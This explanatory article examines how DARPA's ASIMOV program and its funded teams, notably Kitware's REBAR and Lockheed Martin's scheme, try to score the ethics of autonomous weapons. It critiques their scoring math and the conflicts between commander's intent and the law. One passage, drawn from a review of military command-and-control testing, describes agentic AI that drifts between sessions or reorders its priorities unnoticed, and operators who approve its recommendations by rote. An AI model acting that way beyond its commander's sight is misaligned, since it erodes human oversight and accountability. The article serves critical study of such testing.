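# How DARPA's ASIMOV program tries to score the ethics of autonomous weapons

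## What did DARPA ask researchers to measure?

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology research for the US military. The program pays companies and universities to develop tests for autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. DARPA wants the tests to measure two things: how hard it is to act ethically in a given military situation, and how ready a particular weapon is to do so. The program is named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who published the Three Laws of Robotics in 1942. It is unrelated to the ASIMOV robot-safety benchmark that Google DeepMind introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

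The program began in January 2024 with a call for proposals, DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). DARPA wrote that people had debated the ethics of AI since at least 1942, but that the debate had stayed qualitative, with little that an outsider could measure and verify. It proposed Autonomy Readiness Levels (ARLs), modeled on two scales from engineering. Technology readiness levels, which date from the 1970s, rate how close a technology is to practical use, and manufacturing readiness levels followed in the 1990s. With ARLs, a weapon might one day be rated level 5 for one ethical principle and level 8 for another.

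Ethical readiness levels are only loosely analogous to technology readiness levels. A technology moves up the readiness scale when someone demonstrates it, first in a laboratory and later in the field. DARPA did not specify an equivalent step for ethics. It asked the research teams to propose the number of levels, the definition of each and the method of scoring. It expected ASIMOV to produce a worked template for weapons rather than a complete set of levels. Later programs could develop that template into a formal standard.

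DARPA chose lethal weapons because it considers them the most demanding case. It argued that self-driving cars and large language models have plenty of training data and fairly controlled surroundings, whereas a weapon must operate with little information in hostile, changing surroundings. By this reasoning, a benchmark that works for weapons should also work for less demanding uses, which explains why a program with civilian ambitions starts with targeting. However, a test built around military orders may be of little use for a hospital robot.

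ASIMOV does not build weapons. When DARPA (2024) announced the contracts in December 2024, it also ruled out developing autonomous systems or algorithms for them, so the teams have to test existing algorithms. DARPA is mainly interested in how a weapon reasons through an ethically complicated engagement, rather than how well its camera recognises a tank. The two are hard to separate, because a system that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer would be reasoning from unreliable information.

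### The values and the five principles

DARPA uses "military operational values" to mean the principles and standards that guide military personnel's decisions during operations. To make the term testable, DARPA tied it to existing written rules, including international humanitarian law (IHL) and the rules of engagement. IHL governs conduct in war, requiring fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbidding civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The rules of engagement are orders stating when and how a force may use weapons in a given operation. DARPA also singled out commander's intent, a commander's short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. It said it did so partly because systems in its recent programs had performed better when their designers explicitly built in military values.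 What a weapon should do when commander's intent conflicts with ethics is a separate problem.

The benchmark is based on the five Responsible AI principles that the Defense Department adopted for its use of AI. DARPA asked each team to break every principle into "key attributes" and each attribute into behaviours, and gave an example for each. The table pairs DARPA's examples with short definitions from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the software company Kitware, one of the funded teams, built with its partners.

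| Principle | What it asks for | DARPA's example attribute | DARPA's example behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and stay responsible for the AI | Exercise care | Operators and system take the care that the situation demands |
| Equitable | Organisations take deliberate steps against unintended bias | Minimize bias | Developers took such steps in development, testing and deployment |
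| Traceable | Personnel understand how the AI works and how developers made it | Transparent method | Developers used auditable methods, data sources and documentation |
| Reliable | The AI has defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in them | Testing for safety, security and effectiveness | The system can disengage or deactivate when it behaves in unintended ways |
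| Governable | The AI does its intended job, avoids unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Fulfill intended function | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences |

Two of DARPA's five example behaviours, those for Traceable and Equitable, describe the developers' conduct rather than the weapon's. A simulated flight can't show whether an engineer kept good records, so a team that wants to score either principle must find other evidence or redefine it as something a simulator can show. DARPA also matches behaviours to principles a little arbitrarily. Its example puts the ability to disengage under Reliable, but the definitions that Diller and colleagues use put it under Governable.

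Governable is the clearest example of how a principle becomes a number. Its example attribute is that the system fulfils its intended function, and the behaviour under that attribute is detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. Below the behaviour are observables, which are quantities that testers can record from a run. DARPA's possible observables include the ability to predict an unintended consequence, an estimate of collateral damage, and the ability to move to another target. In a simulated strike, testers could record whether the weapon raised its estimate of civilian harm when a bystander walked into the blast radius, and whether it then broke off the attack. Each team uses its own method to combine many such records into one score for Governable.

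### Reference, Instance, Approach

DARPA named the parts of a test. The Reference is the benchmark, in this case the one for autonomous weapons. An Instance is a scenario to which testers apply the benchmark, such as an aircraft searching for a target on the ground. An Approach is the algorithm being tested, and testers can try several Approaches on the same Instance. DARPA compared the scheme to the National Electrical Code, a compilation of American wiring standards. In this comparison, the Reference is like the part of the code for factories, an Instance is like a particular safety problem in a factory, and an Approach is like one electrician's procedure for dealing with that problem.

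The Reference rates how ethically difficult the Instance is and how well the Approach behaved there. DARPA wanted teams to raise the difficulty step by step, for instance by cutting communications bandwidth, changing the rules of engagement halfway through or adding an enemy who uses deception. To produce enough cases, each team has to build a simulator that can generate scenes as infrared and optical cameras, laser sensors and radar would record them.

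DARPA asked for "test ports", access points through which the benchmark reads a system's intermediate reasoning as well as its output, because a weapon's final decision gives little evidence about its ethics. A drone may hold fire because it recognised an ambulance or because fog hid the target, and the two cases look identical from outside. DARPA speculated that testers might one day count ethical true and false positives, the way engineers now count a classifier's hits and false alarms. This kind of testing requires an algorithm to be a "white box", open to full inspection, or at least a "gray box", open in part. A manufacturer that sells a sealed product would have to open it up before anyone could score it this way.

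### How DARPA planned to grade the benchmarks

DARPA also needed to judge the teams' work, partly to decide whose funding to continue, and for this the solicitation set out three metrics.

Coverage is the share of cases that a benchmark can measure. In DARPA's example, a team runs 1,000 scenarios and the benchmark measures 800 of them, so Coverage is 80 percent. The target is 80 percent for the program's first phase and 95 percent for the second. DARPA let the benchmark's users set the number of conditions it must cover, and expected more than 100.

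Repeatability measures how often the scores stay the same when a scenario changes slightly. If a team tests 50 scenarios that differ only in minor ways, such as one missing test port or a radar scene in place of an infrared one, and 30 return the same scores, Repeatability is 60 percent. The target is 68 percent at first, then 95 percent.

Compactness applies only in the second phase, when the teams have to make their benchmarks small enough for military testers to run. If a benchmark needs 100 inputs and a trimmed version needs 40, Compactness is 100/40, or 2.5. DARPA set no Compactness target and planned to agree on one with the testers. The trimmed version has to meet the second-phase Repeatability target and keep 90 percent of the team's first-phase Coverage. On a literal reading, a team that had only just reached 80 percent Coverage could trim its benchmark to 72 percent and still qualify,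 even though DARPA wants 95 percent from the second phase overall.

These metrics measure breadth, consistency and economy, and a benchmark could do well on all of them while its ethical verdicts were wrong. Coverage counts a scenario if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error", so a high mark for a strike on a clinic would count as long as the software finished running. DARPA describes Repeatability in two different ways. Its formula counts how often the benchmark returns the correct level, but its worked example counts how often the scores agree with one another, and a benchmark that gave every weapon level 5 would get a perfect score by that second method. The formula can only be used if someone knows the correct level in advance, and the solicitation lists "ground truth" among the items each team supplies for its own benchmark.

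DARPA planned for a government team to verify the benchmarks independently and decide whether the Coverage was acceptable, and for an outside advisory group to review how the tested algorithms had behaved. These reviewers would therefore have to judge whether a verdict is ethically right, and none of the three metrics records their judgment.

### The teams, the money and the schedule

DARPA awarded contracts to seven research organisations, which it calls performers: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. The University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University under a multiyear contract, according to the ASU News article *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The New Republic reported budget requests of $5 million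 for 2024 and $22 million for 2025. Several sources told the magazine that DARPA had split the work into small, partial awards. Lockheed Martin and RTX are large weapons makers, and a philosopher from a rejected team mocked the choice of RTX to work out the ethics of weapons it would build itself.

The advisory group covers the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of the work. DARPA wanted it to bring in views from outside military operational values by commenting on how the teams broke the principles down, judging the simulated scenes from a human point of view and reviewing the results of each round of tests. The group makes no decisions, and DARPA agreed to review its input but did not promise to act on it. A separate panel of open-source developers comments on the simulators and algorithms.

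"We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," program manager T. J. Klausutis said in DARPA's announcement, which
 also quoted Klausutis calling the effort "wildly aspirational". At a minimum, Klausutis expected progress towards consensus and a better set of questions for later researchers. That is much less ambitious than the common language for ethical autonomy described in the solicitation, and probably a fairer standard for judging the program.

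DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. In the first, the teams would break down the principles, build their simulators and set thresholds for the lower readiness levels. DARPA could then drop some teams or narrow their work. The second phase, which was optional for DARPA, would add field data, thresholds for the higher levels and harder scenarios, including perfidy (feigning protected status, for example as a wounded soldier, in order to attack). Keller's report on CoVar's contract, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, gave the same schedule, so DARPA had kept the plan at least until it awarded the contracts.

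Work was just beginning around the end of 2024, so the first phase would have ended near the end of 2025. Searches found no public record that the second phase went ahead. In January 2026, DARPA's program page, *ASIMOV*, restated the aims but mentioned neither a second phase nor any results. The agency's budget books for 2026 and 2027 might settle the question, but searches did not find them. The REBAR paper appeared in May 2026, some months after the first phase should have ended. That timing is equally consistent with a second phase and with a team writing up its first year and waiting for clearance.

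In December 2024 DARPA said that the work would be public and that it intended the eventual tools to be open for the world to use. In the solicitation, DARPA had told teams to expect to need its permission before publishing anything about the program. The work can still be public under that condition, but outsiders see only what DARPA has approved. REBAR carries such an approval for public release. No record was found of DARPA publishing any team's Coverage, Repeatability or Compactness figures.

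### Do the rules behind the benchmark still stand?

ASIMOV relies on two pieces of Defense Department policy, one of which is the five principles. The department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has been changing course on AI. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes three January 2026 memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. A search found no official document that formally withdraws the principles, and none from 2026 that reaffirms them. Diller and colleagues still built on them in May 2026, but that is evidence of researchers' habits more than of what the department now enforces.

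The other is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023) replaced one from 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite, and asked what would offset those risks if the new text sped up fielding or compressed testing. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, but no record of a finished update came to light, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. Congress may also add rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and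 autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), though its approval alone does not make them law.

DARPA's plan for the second phase includes scenarios in which the weapon's decisions have to conform to Directive 3000.09, so a team that encoded the 2023 text might have to revise its tests after every annual review. An update could also change the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and picks targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile it directs. If the department agreed, a benchmark for autonomous weapons would have to cover command software too.

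## How does a weapon system get an ethical score?

Kitware's team published a benchmark called REBAR in May 2026. It has a complete scoring method, which the team has tried on a simulated drone. Lockheed Martin's team has proposed a different scheme but has not reported testing it. Both schemes break down the five Responsible AI principles, as DARPA asked, but they treat a failure very differently.

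### From a principle to a simulated flight

REBAR keeps DARPA's four levels, from principles down to observables. In an example from Diller and colleagues, the key attribute is object detection, a behaviour under it is detecting the objects that matter to the task, and an observable under that behaviour is detecting one specific vehicle. The levels form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that links run only downwards. One behaviour can belong to several key attributes, and one key attribute can count towards several principles, so a single failure can affect the results for more than one principle.

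To create a test, someone writes a mission and a scenario in ordinary English. Prose2JSON, software that uses a large language model, converts the text into a specification that a simulator can load. The specification covers the surroundings, the weapon's capabilities and where people and vehicles may be. The text can include ranges, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A second program varies the settings systematically and can expand one scenario into tens of thousands of versions. Testers can make a scenario harder with worse weather, a degraded GPS signal or more bystanders, or produce many equally difficult versions, called "equi-ethical".

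The simulator places the objects, checks that none overlap and renders the scene. The drone's own software then flies the mission. The simulator and the drone write logs at regular intervals, and REBAR extracts the observables from those logs. Diller and colleagues mention using a language model to calculate and explain a scenario's ethical difficulty, but the scoring method they describe uses lookup tables.

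### How REBAR rates difficulty

Each observable has a table of key factors, the conditions that make it harder to achieve. For spotting vehicles from the air, the example table lists the time from solar noon, rain, fog and altitude, and converts each to a common scale that runs up to 100. An altitude of 500 metres rates 10, and 6,000 metres rates 100. The observable's difficulty in a given run is the lowest of the four ratings. In one of the team's examples, a drone flies at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, in light rain and slightly thicker fog. The light rain rates 20 and the other factors rate higher, so the difficulty is 20.

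Diller and colleagues use the lowest factor value out of caution. Finding a vehicle through heavy rain on a fogless day doesn't show how a drone copes with fog, so the test shouldn't certify the drone for bad conditions in general. To earn an 80, a drone has to succeed when every factor is at 80 or above.

The rule produces some odd ratings, though. By the same table, a flight at 6,000 metres, in darkness and the heaviest rain but with no fog, has a difficulty of 10, the same as a low flight at noon in clear weather. The rule is also cautious only when the drone succeeds. If the drone misses the vehicle on the dark, rainy flight, the result counts as a failure at the easiest level, which makes the drone look much worse than it is.

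### Why failing a test can raise the score

Each observable is scored as a pass or a failure. In the vehicle example, the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that contain it, counting only detections that its software rates at 35 percent confidence or more. A pass receives the difficulty rating as its score. Some observables also add a small bonus of four times the margin over the threshold, so detecting the vehicle in 75 percent of the frames would add one point. A failure receives no score rather than a zero, so it is left out of the calculation at the next level up.

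A behaviour's score is the lowest score among its successful observables, and a key attribute's score is the lowest among its behaviours. A separate confidence figure records the share of successes. Diller and colleagues work through an example with two runs, three observables and no bonuses:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1 (difficulty 30) | Pass: 30 | Fail: no score |
| Observable 2 (difficulty 80) | Pass: 80 | Pass: 80 |
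| Observable 3 (difficulty 50) | Pass: 50 | Pass: 50 |
| Behaviour 1 (observables 1 and 2) | 30, confidence 100% | 80, confidence 50% |
| Behaviour 2 (observable 3) | 50, confidence 100% | 50, confidence 100% |
| Key attribute (both behaviours) | 30, confidence 100% | 50, confidence 66% |

In the first run, the drone passes every observable, and the key attribute scores 30, the number for the easiest one. In the second run, the drone fails that observable. This failure raises the score to 50, the next lowest number, because the 30 no longer counts. Averaged over the two runs, the key attribute has a score of 40 and a confidence of 83 percent.

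The score reflects the difficulty of what the drone passed, and the confidence shows how much it passed. Neither makes sense alone. Suppose the easiest observable is noticing a bystander in plain view. A drone that misses the bystander every time would score 50 at 66 percent confidence, while a drone that never fails would score 30 at 100 percent. A commander who compared only the scores would choose the drone that misses the bystander.

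Even together, the two numbers don't show which observable failed. If a node covered 135 observables and the drone always failed the same one, the node's confidence would still be above 99 percent. The tester has to look down the graph to find out whether that failure is trivial or a reason to ground the drone.

The team's formula for confidence also doesn't match its table. The formula divides the number of child nodes that have a score by the total number of child nodes. In the example's second run, both of the key attribute's children, the two behaviours, have scores, so the formula gives 100 percent. The table's 66 percent appears to come from counting observables, two out of three of which passed. The table's method is safer, because under the formula the failure would raise the key attribute's score from 30 to 50 without lowering its confidence.

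### The drone that marked targets near civilians

For its trial, the team used a fairly simple search program on a simulated quadrotor. The drone receives a rough location for an enemy asset, such as a mobile radar, along with a list of priorities and the age of the intelligence. It flies to the area, sweeps it in parallel lines, and reports what it finds. When the team changed only the order of the priorities, the drone chose a different route, which at least shows that its instructions affect its behaviour.

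The team broke the five principles down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables for this mission. It then varied the direction of approach, the concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians to generate 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty. The listed values allow only 72 combinations, so the team must have varied something else or repeated some combinations.

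Diller and colleagues report results for five of the 43 key attributes, at eight of the 12 difficulty levels. The drone did well at classifying civilians, classifying enemy forces and detecting objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But confidence was low that it would refrain from marking targets near bystanders, even in configurations with low difficulty ratings. The team concluded that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely.

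That conclusion is useful, and a single average over the five attributes could have hidden it. But the failure was probably not hard to find. The team's listed conditions for engaging a target are a confident detection, sightings from several angles and consistent labels from frame to frame. These all help establish that the target is real, but none concerns who is standing next to it. A benchmark ought to catch a drone that apparently has no rule for holding back, so catching this one is weak evidence that the benchmark would catch a subtler fault. The low difficulty ratings also mean less than they seem to, because a single easy factor is enough to make a rating low.

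The team published no overall score for any of the five principles. It also tested only one drone program, so there is no evidence yet that REBAR ranks a careful system above a careless one. Diller and colleagues plan to try more scenarios and a variety of systems.

They also acknowledge some limits of the method. Building the graph and the programs that read the logs takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the military task. Generative AI might do some of that work, but keeping its output grounded remains a problem. A simulator also can't measure some important things, such as whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware resists tampering. The ability to switch a weapon off is one of the most basic requirements of the Governable principle, and a high Governable score from simulation alone wouldn't show that the weapon meets it.

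### Is fog an ethical difficulty?

In its solicitation, DARPA asked for a weapon's ethical performance to be evaluated "independently from its technical performance". But REBAR's example table for spotting vehicles lists only conditions that make them hard to see. On the team's broader five-point scale of "ethical tensions", the example for the easiest level is a drone finding an object in an open field on a clear day, and the example for the hardest is finding it in a cluttered place on a rainy day. Neither involves a moral choice. An enemy convoy parked beside a hospital at noon on a clear day would be easy by this measure, although a military lawyer would find it a hard case.

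Poor visibility can raise the ethical question of whether a weapon has enough information to fire. A responsible soldier in that position would often hold back. Fog would be a fair measure of ethical difficulty if the observable were restraint under uncertainty. In the vehicle example, though, the observable is whether the drone detects the vehicle, so the fog tests the drone's sensors. DARPA is partly responsible for the confusion, since its list of possible observables includes both object detection and weather.

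REBAR can separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Testers can replace the drone's vision with perfect or deliberately degraded information about the scene. If a drone with perfect information still marks a target beside a crowd, its reasoning is at fault. The published results don't include this comparison, but they suggest a problem with reasoning, because the drone was good at recognising bystanders and bad at holding back near them. The team's listed settings for the trial also include the density and proximity of civilians and leave out rain and fog, so the trial comes closer to testing ethics than the example table does.

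### Lockheed Martin's two-part score

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the Lockheed Martin team's plan. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wrote the paper with Alan Wagner of Penn State and Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin. It is undated, but it was on the program of the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Robotics and Automation (WECRA)* in Los Angeles on 21 August 2025.

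Like Kitware's team, they use a graph. Its top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. They divide this into claims that the weapon follows each of the five principles, then keep dividing those into smaller claims until test data can support each one directly. Engineers call this kind of structured argument an assurance case.

The score for each principle has two parts. The first is an integer for compliance with international humanitarian law. A 0 means the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum. The second part is optional and consists of letters for ethical capabilities beyond what the law requires. An A is for "double intention", the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that attackers must actively try to reduce civilian harm and make some sacrifice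 to do so, even when the harm would be an unintended side effect. A B is for honour, and a D is for help with difficult choices, such as how to respond to an armed child soldier. A weapon could therefore be rated 2A for the Responsible principle.

Keeping the law separate from the rest makes sense because no amount of honour can compensate for an illegal strike. But Arkin and colleagues don't say what a percentage improvement on legality would measure. It could be a reduction in expected civilian deaths. The letter C stands for "Jus ad Bellum assurance", which would concern whether the war itself is just, and it's hard to see how a drone could have that capability. It may be a slip for *jus post bellum*, justice after war. They discuss that subject, including the risk that lawful killings create a new generation of enemies, but don't assign it a letter.

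The final score draws on three ratings. The team rates the difficulty of the scenario and the capability of the weapon before any simulation begins, then rates the weapon's activity, meaning its behaviour in many simulated versions of the scenario. Part of the capability rating comes from design documents and testing records, which could supply the evidence of developers' conduct needed to assess principles such as Traceable. Arkin and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the three ratings, and the choice could matter a good deal. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) shows in a synthetic example that changing the weighting method reversed the ranking of two scenarios.

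The example comes from Arkin's 2009 book on lethal robots. An armed drone flies a fixed path and is allowed to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside kill zones that the mission planners have marked. In the second zone it finds an enemy convoy. A regional hospital is close by to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a lone taxi is parked to the south. The drone's controller then tries to attack.

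The convoy is a permitted target in a permitted place, so a system that checked only those two rules would fire. A lawful attack would also have to avoid excessive harm to the people in the hospital and the apartments. A drone that chose a smaller weapon, or waited for the convoy to move on, might also earn an A for double intention. This only illustrates how the scheme could work, because Arkin and colleagues don't score the case or report any test results.

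The case also shows the main difference from REBAR. The Lockheed Martin scheme gives the drone a 0 if its planned use is illegal. In REBAR, a drone that endangered the hospital would fail some observables, which would be excluded from its score and lower its confidence. A commander in a hurry is more likely to notice a 0 than lower confidence.

### From the simulator to the field

DARPA conceded in the solicitation that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what sensors pick up in the real world, and it planned to calibrate the simulators with field data from the second phase. This would check whether the simulated images resemble real ones, but not whether a weapon that spares bystanders in a simulator also spares them outside it. Testing that would require running the same scenarios in the field, and neither team has reported doing so.

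Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined the step from test to field for a different kind of system, agentic AI that helps commanders plan operations and direct forces. Agentic AI is software that pursues goals, uses tools and retains what it has learned. They did not assess ASIMOV, but Heather Frase is at Veraitech, which Kitware (2024) named as a member of its team when announcing its $3.9 million ASIMOV contract.

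Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that repeated trials sample a stable process, and another is that test evidence stays valid until someone formally changes the system. Both become doubtful for an agent that carries memories from one session to the next, because its behaviour can shift while its version number stays the same. Testers also assume that the system's objective is fixed, but an agent may reorder its priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the two can look identical from outside. They conclude that such a system can meet every procedural requirement for testing without giving good grounds to predict its behaviour in service.

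The review draws these problems from published descriptions of testing methods and agentic systems, and includes no experiments. It excludes narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning. Kitware's drone follows a set search pattern and engages under set conditions, so it seems closer to those simpler systems than to the agents in the review. The criticism would apply much more strongly to a weapon that made its own plans and learned between missions. A confidence of 83 percent would then describe the software as tested, but might not describe it a month later.

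Richard and colleagues think that testers can still defend narrower claims, tied to a particular mission and set of conditions, if the evidence has an expiry date and someone monitors the system after deployment. They point to driverless cars, whose developers list the roads, weather and speeds a car should handle and then test it in those conditions. Such a list is harder to write for war, because an enemy is trying to create conditions nobody planned for.

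On this view, the REBAR trial supports a claim about one drone program in one simulated setting. The drone's failure is easier to act on than a success would have been, because marking targets beside simulated civilians is reason enough to keep it away from real ones. Even if it had held back in all 215 configurations, it would still have needed a field trial with real cameras before anyone could rely on it near civilians.

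## Whose values does the score express?

The teams score weapons against military operational values, but their definitions of those values vary. Arkin and colleagues include international humanitarian law, the commander's intent and "normative ethical values", meaning moral standards that go beyond the law. Kitware lists military ethics, the laws of war and the commander's intent. The commander's intent differs from the other items on both lists because it is what one officer wants done in a particular operation, not a limit on what any force may do.

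DARPA singled out commander's intent in the solicitation, but intent is one of eleven entries in its example list of observables for a weapon's engagement reasoning. Others include the rules of engagement, no-strike lists and estimates of collateral damage. DARPA didn't rank the entries and asked the teams to explain how they would weight the parts of a score. Each team therefore has to decide how much a weapon's score should drop for departing from the commander's intent and how much for endangering a hospital.

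CoVar plans to represent intent directly in its testing system, GEARS (Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems). *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems* (Oxford, 2025) reports that GEARS will use knowledge graphs, or networks of linked facts, to describe both the scenario and the commander's intent in a form that people and machines can read. CoVar promises a "mathematics of ethics" that turns these graphs into ratings of how ethically challenging a scenario is. A partner, Duality AI, will provide the simulator, according to Military Embedded Systems. All of this is a plan, and searches found no technical paper on ASIMOV from CoVar, RTX or Systems & Technology Research, so it is unclear what GEARS would do with an intent that conflicts with the law.

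### When intent, law and ethics conflict

DARPA wanted the second phase to include such conflicts, for instance over targets close to non-combatants.

The convoy case from Arkin and colleagues, in which a drone finds a permitted target near a hospital and an apartment building, can show what is at stake. They don't state the commander's intent, so suppose it is to keep enemy reinforcements away from a bridge that friendly troops will cross at dawn. The drone has three options:

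| Option | Commander's intent | Law | Wider ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a large bomb now | Met | Illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Worst for the patients and residents |
| Fire a small missile at the lead vehicle | Partly met, because the convoy is only delayed | Lawful if the drone limits the expected harm | Some risk to civilians and some to the troops |
| Wait until the convoy leaves the area | At risk, because the convoy may reach the bridge | Lawful | Best for the patients and residents, but troops may die |

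If the bombing would be illegal, it should get a failing score, however well it serves the commander. Soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, and a benchmark that gave partial credit for the destroyed convoy would reward a war crime. The Lockheed Martin scheme covers this case with its score of 0.

But intent also affects what is legal, because the military advantage of destroying this convoy depends on how much the bridge matters to the operation. A commander who exaggerates the bridge's importance could make an excessive strike look proportionate. A benchmark that uses the stated intent without checking it would then give the weapon a high score for that strike.

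The choice between the small missile and waiting is harder, because both may be lawful. Arkin and colleagues would give credit for giving something up to protect civilians. They also say that the honourable choice is sometimes to abandon an attack, and a drone that did so could completely fail to carry out its commander's intent. They count intent among the military operational values, but neither the number nor the letters in their score are reserved for it. So a commander could read a rating of 2B without learning whether the drone tends to finish its missions.

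Arkin and colleagues give another case in which law and conscience differ. A soldier may legally shoot an openly hostile child soldier because soldiers have a right to defend themselves, but Arkin and colleagues ask whether the soldier has an alternative. An uncrewed drone has no life of its own to defend, so it can usually hold fire unless the child is threatening someone else. A standard copied from human soldiers may therefore be too permissive for a drone.

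DARPA planned to change the rules of engagement during a mission, which creates a subtler problem. A commander might drop the requirement for a second confirmation of the target while the drone is in flight, and the new rules could still be lawful. A test of compliance with the rules would then favour a drone that fires after one confirmation over a more careful drone that keeps checking.

Two benchmarks for language models separate these questions. *WARBENCH* (2026) first measures tactical competence across 136 scenarios, then tests the models on situations where an attack makes tactical sense but the law restricts it, for example because of human shields or cultural heritage sites. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats adherence to legal targeting norms and tolerance for civilian harm as separate research questions. ASIMOV's teams could similarly fail any illegal option,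 then report success for the commander and protection of civilians as two results, so that commanders could see the tradeoff they would still have to make.

### The case for a military standard

DARPA restricted the program to standards "that can be enumerated". This is practical because testers need a written rule before they can record whether a weapon broke it. Military rules already exist, too, and lawyers have argued over them for decades.

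The other argument is about responsibility. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* describes a long-running project to write missions that both people and robots can read. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, and software checks the mission for faults such as a goal that loops back to itself. The researchers believe that people in military units handle moral challenges by relying on training and following lawful orders. They want robots to do what commanders order and nothing that commanders forbid, with legally culpable humans in charge. If a drone departed from lawful orders for moral reasons of its own, its actions would be hard to predict and its commander would be hard to hold responsible for them.

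The project's first checks test whether a mission is coherent, but a coherent mission can still be wrong. The researchers leave testing for the necessary ethical constraints to later checks.

Orders may also fail to cover a situation. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders write directives in advance, setting out what an autonomous system will and won't do, so that moral and legal responsibility stays with them. In its example, an autonomous vessel comes across a stranded ship carrying Australian citizens. If the directive doesn't mention rescues, testers have no statement of the commander's intent to score the vessel against. The paper also suggests testing the commanders themselves, which makes sense because a weapon that follows a commander's intent closely will act badly if that intent is bad.

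The argument from responsibility also assumes that commanders really make the decisions. Richard and colleagues describe a command system that reassigns tasks faster than officers can review them. Once officers routinely approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. Without such a record, the commander may be accountable only formally.

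The main objection to a military standard is that a weapon could score well just by obeying orders. If a ruthless commander stayed just inside the law, a weapon that carried out every order would satisfy the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. Another country could replace the American doctrine with a harsher one and use the same method to certify its own weapons as ethically ready. The law would still set a minimum, but it would be the only ethical constraint.

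DARPA's December 2024 announcement also described testing whether weapons can follow "human ethical norms", a broader standard than military values and one in which civilians in a war zone also have a stake. Army researcher de Melo similarly said in the U.S. Army's *Army researchers expand study of ethics, artificial intelligence* that AI should make decisions that "reflect society's ethical standards", partly so that the public will accept it. ASIMOV's advisory group can voice such views but can't change a score. A high score on a purely military standard would be good evidence that a weapon follows lawful orders, but calling that "ethical readiness" would overstate the result.

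### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Even if everyone agreed on the list of values, someone would have to decide how much each one counts. In July 2025 Akay and colleagues at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra tried to calculate the weights automatically. They acknowledge support from the US Defense Department without naming ASIMOV. Their work is probably connected to the program, because UNSW's ASIMOV team includes experts from their school.

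They want a simulator to explore far more scenarios than people could judge one by one. People would design the ethical measurements beforehand and choose from a shortlist afterwards. The weights are applied between these two steps, so they help determine what reaches the shortlist.

In their example, an autonomous weapon on patrol meets a light enemy armoured formation. They rate each scenario on force protection and proportionality, which represent the military advantage of engaging and how ethically acceptable it is. Force protection averages 15 and proportionality 4 in scenario 1, compared with 8 and 10 in scenario 2. They multiply each average by its weight and add the results. A higher total means the scenario is better suited to using the weapon.

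| How they set the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Difference in entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |
| Divergence from an expert's prior | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |

Scenario 1 ranks first whenever force protection gets more than about 46 percent of the weight. Two of the methods give it more than that and one gives it far less, although the averages are the same each time.

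The methods themselves are open to question. All three start from variance, which measures how much an attribute's value changes from one simulated situation to another. Force protection has 74 percent of its total variance in scenario 1 and 26 percent in scenario 2, while proportionality has 20 percent and 80 percent. Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar in every scenario, because it doesn't help to tell the scenarios apart. But their entropy formula does the opposite. Entropy is highest when a split is even, so the formula gives the larger weight to force protection, which has the more even split. Subtracting each entropy from its maximum value, a common way to reward uneven splits, would give force protection a weight of about 0.38 and put scenario 2 first.

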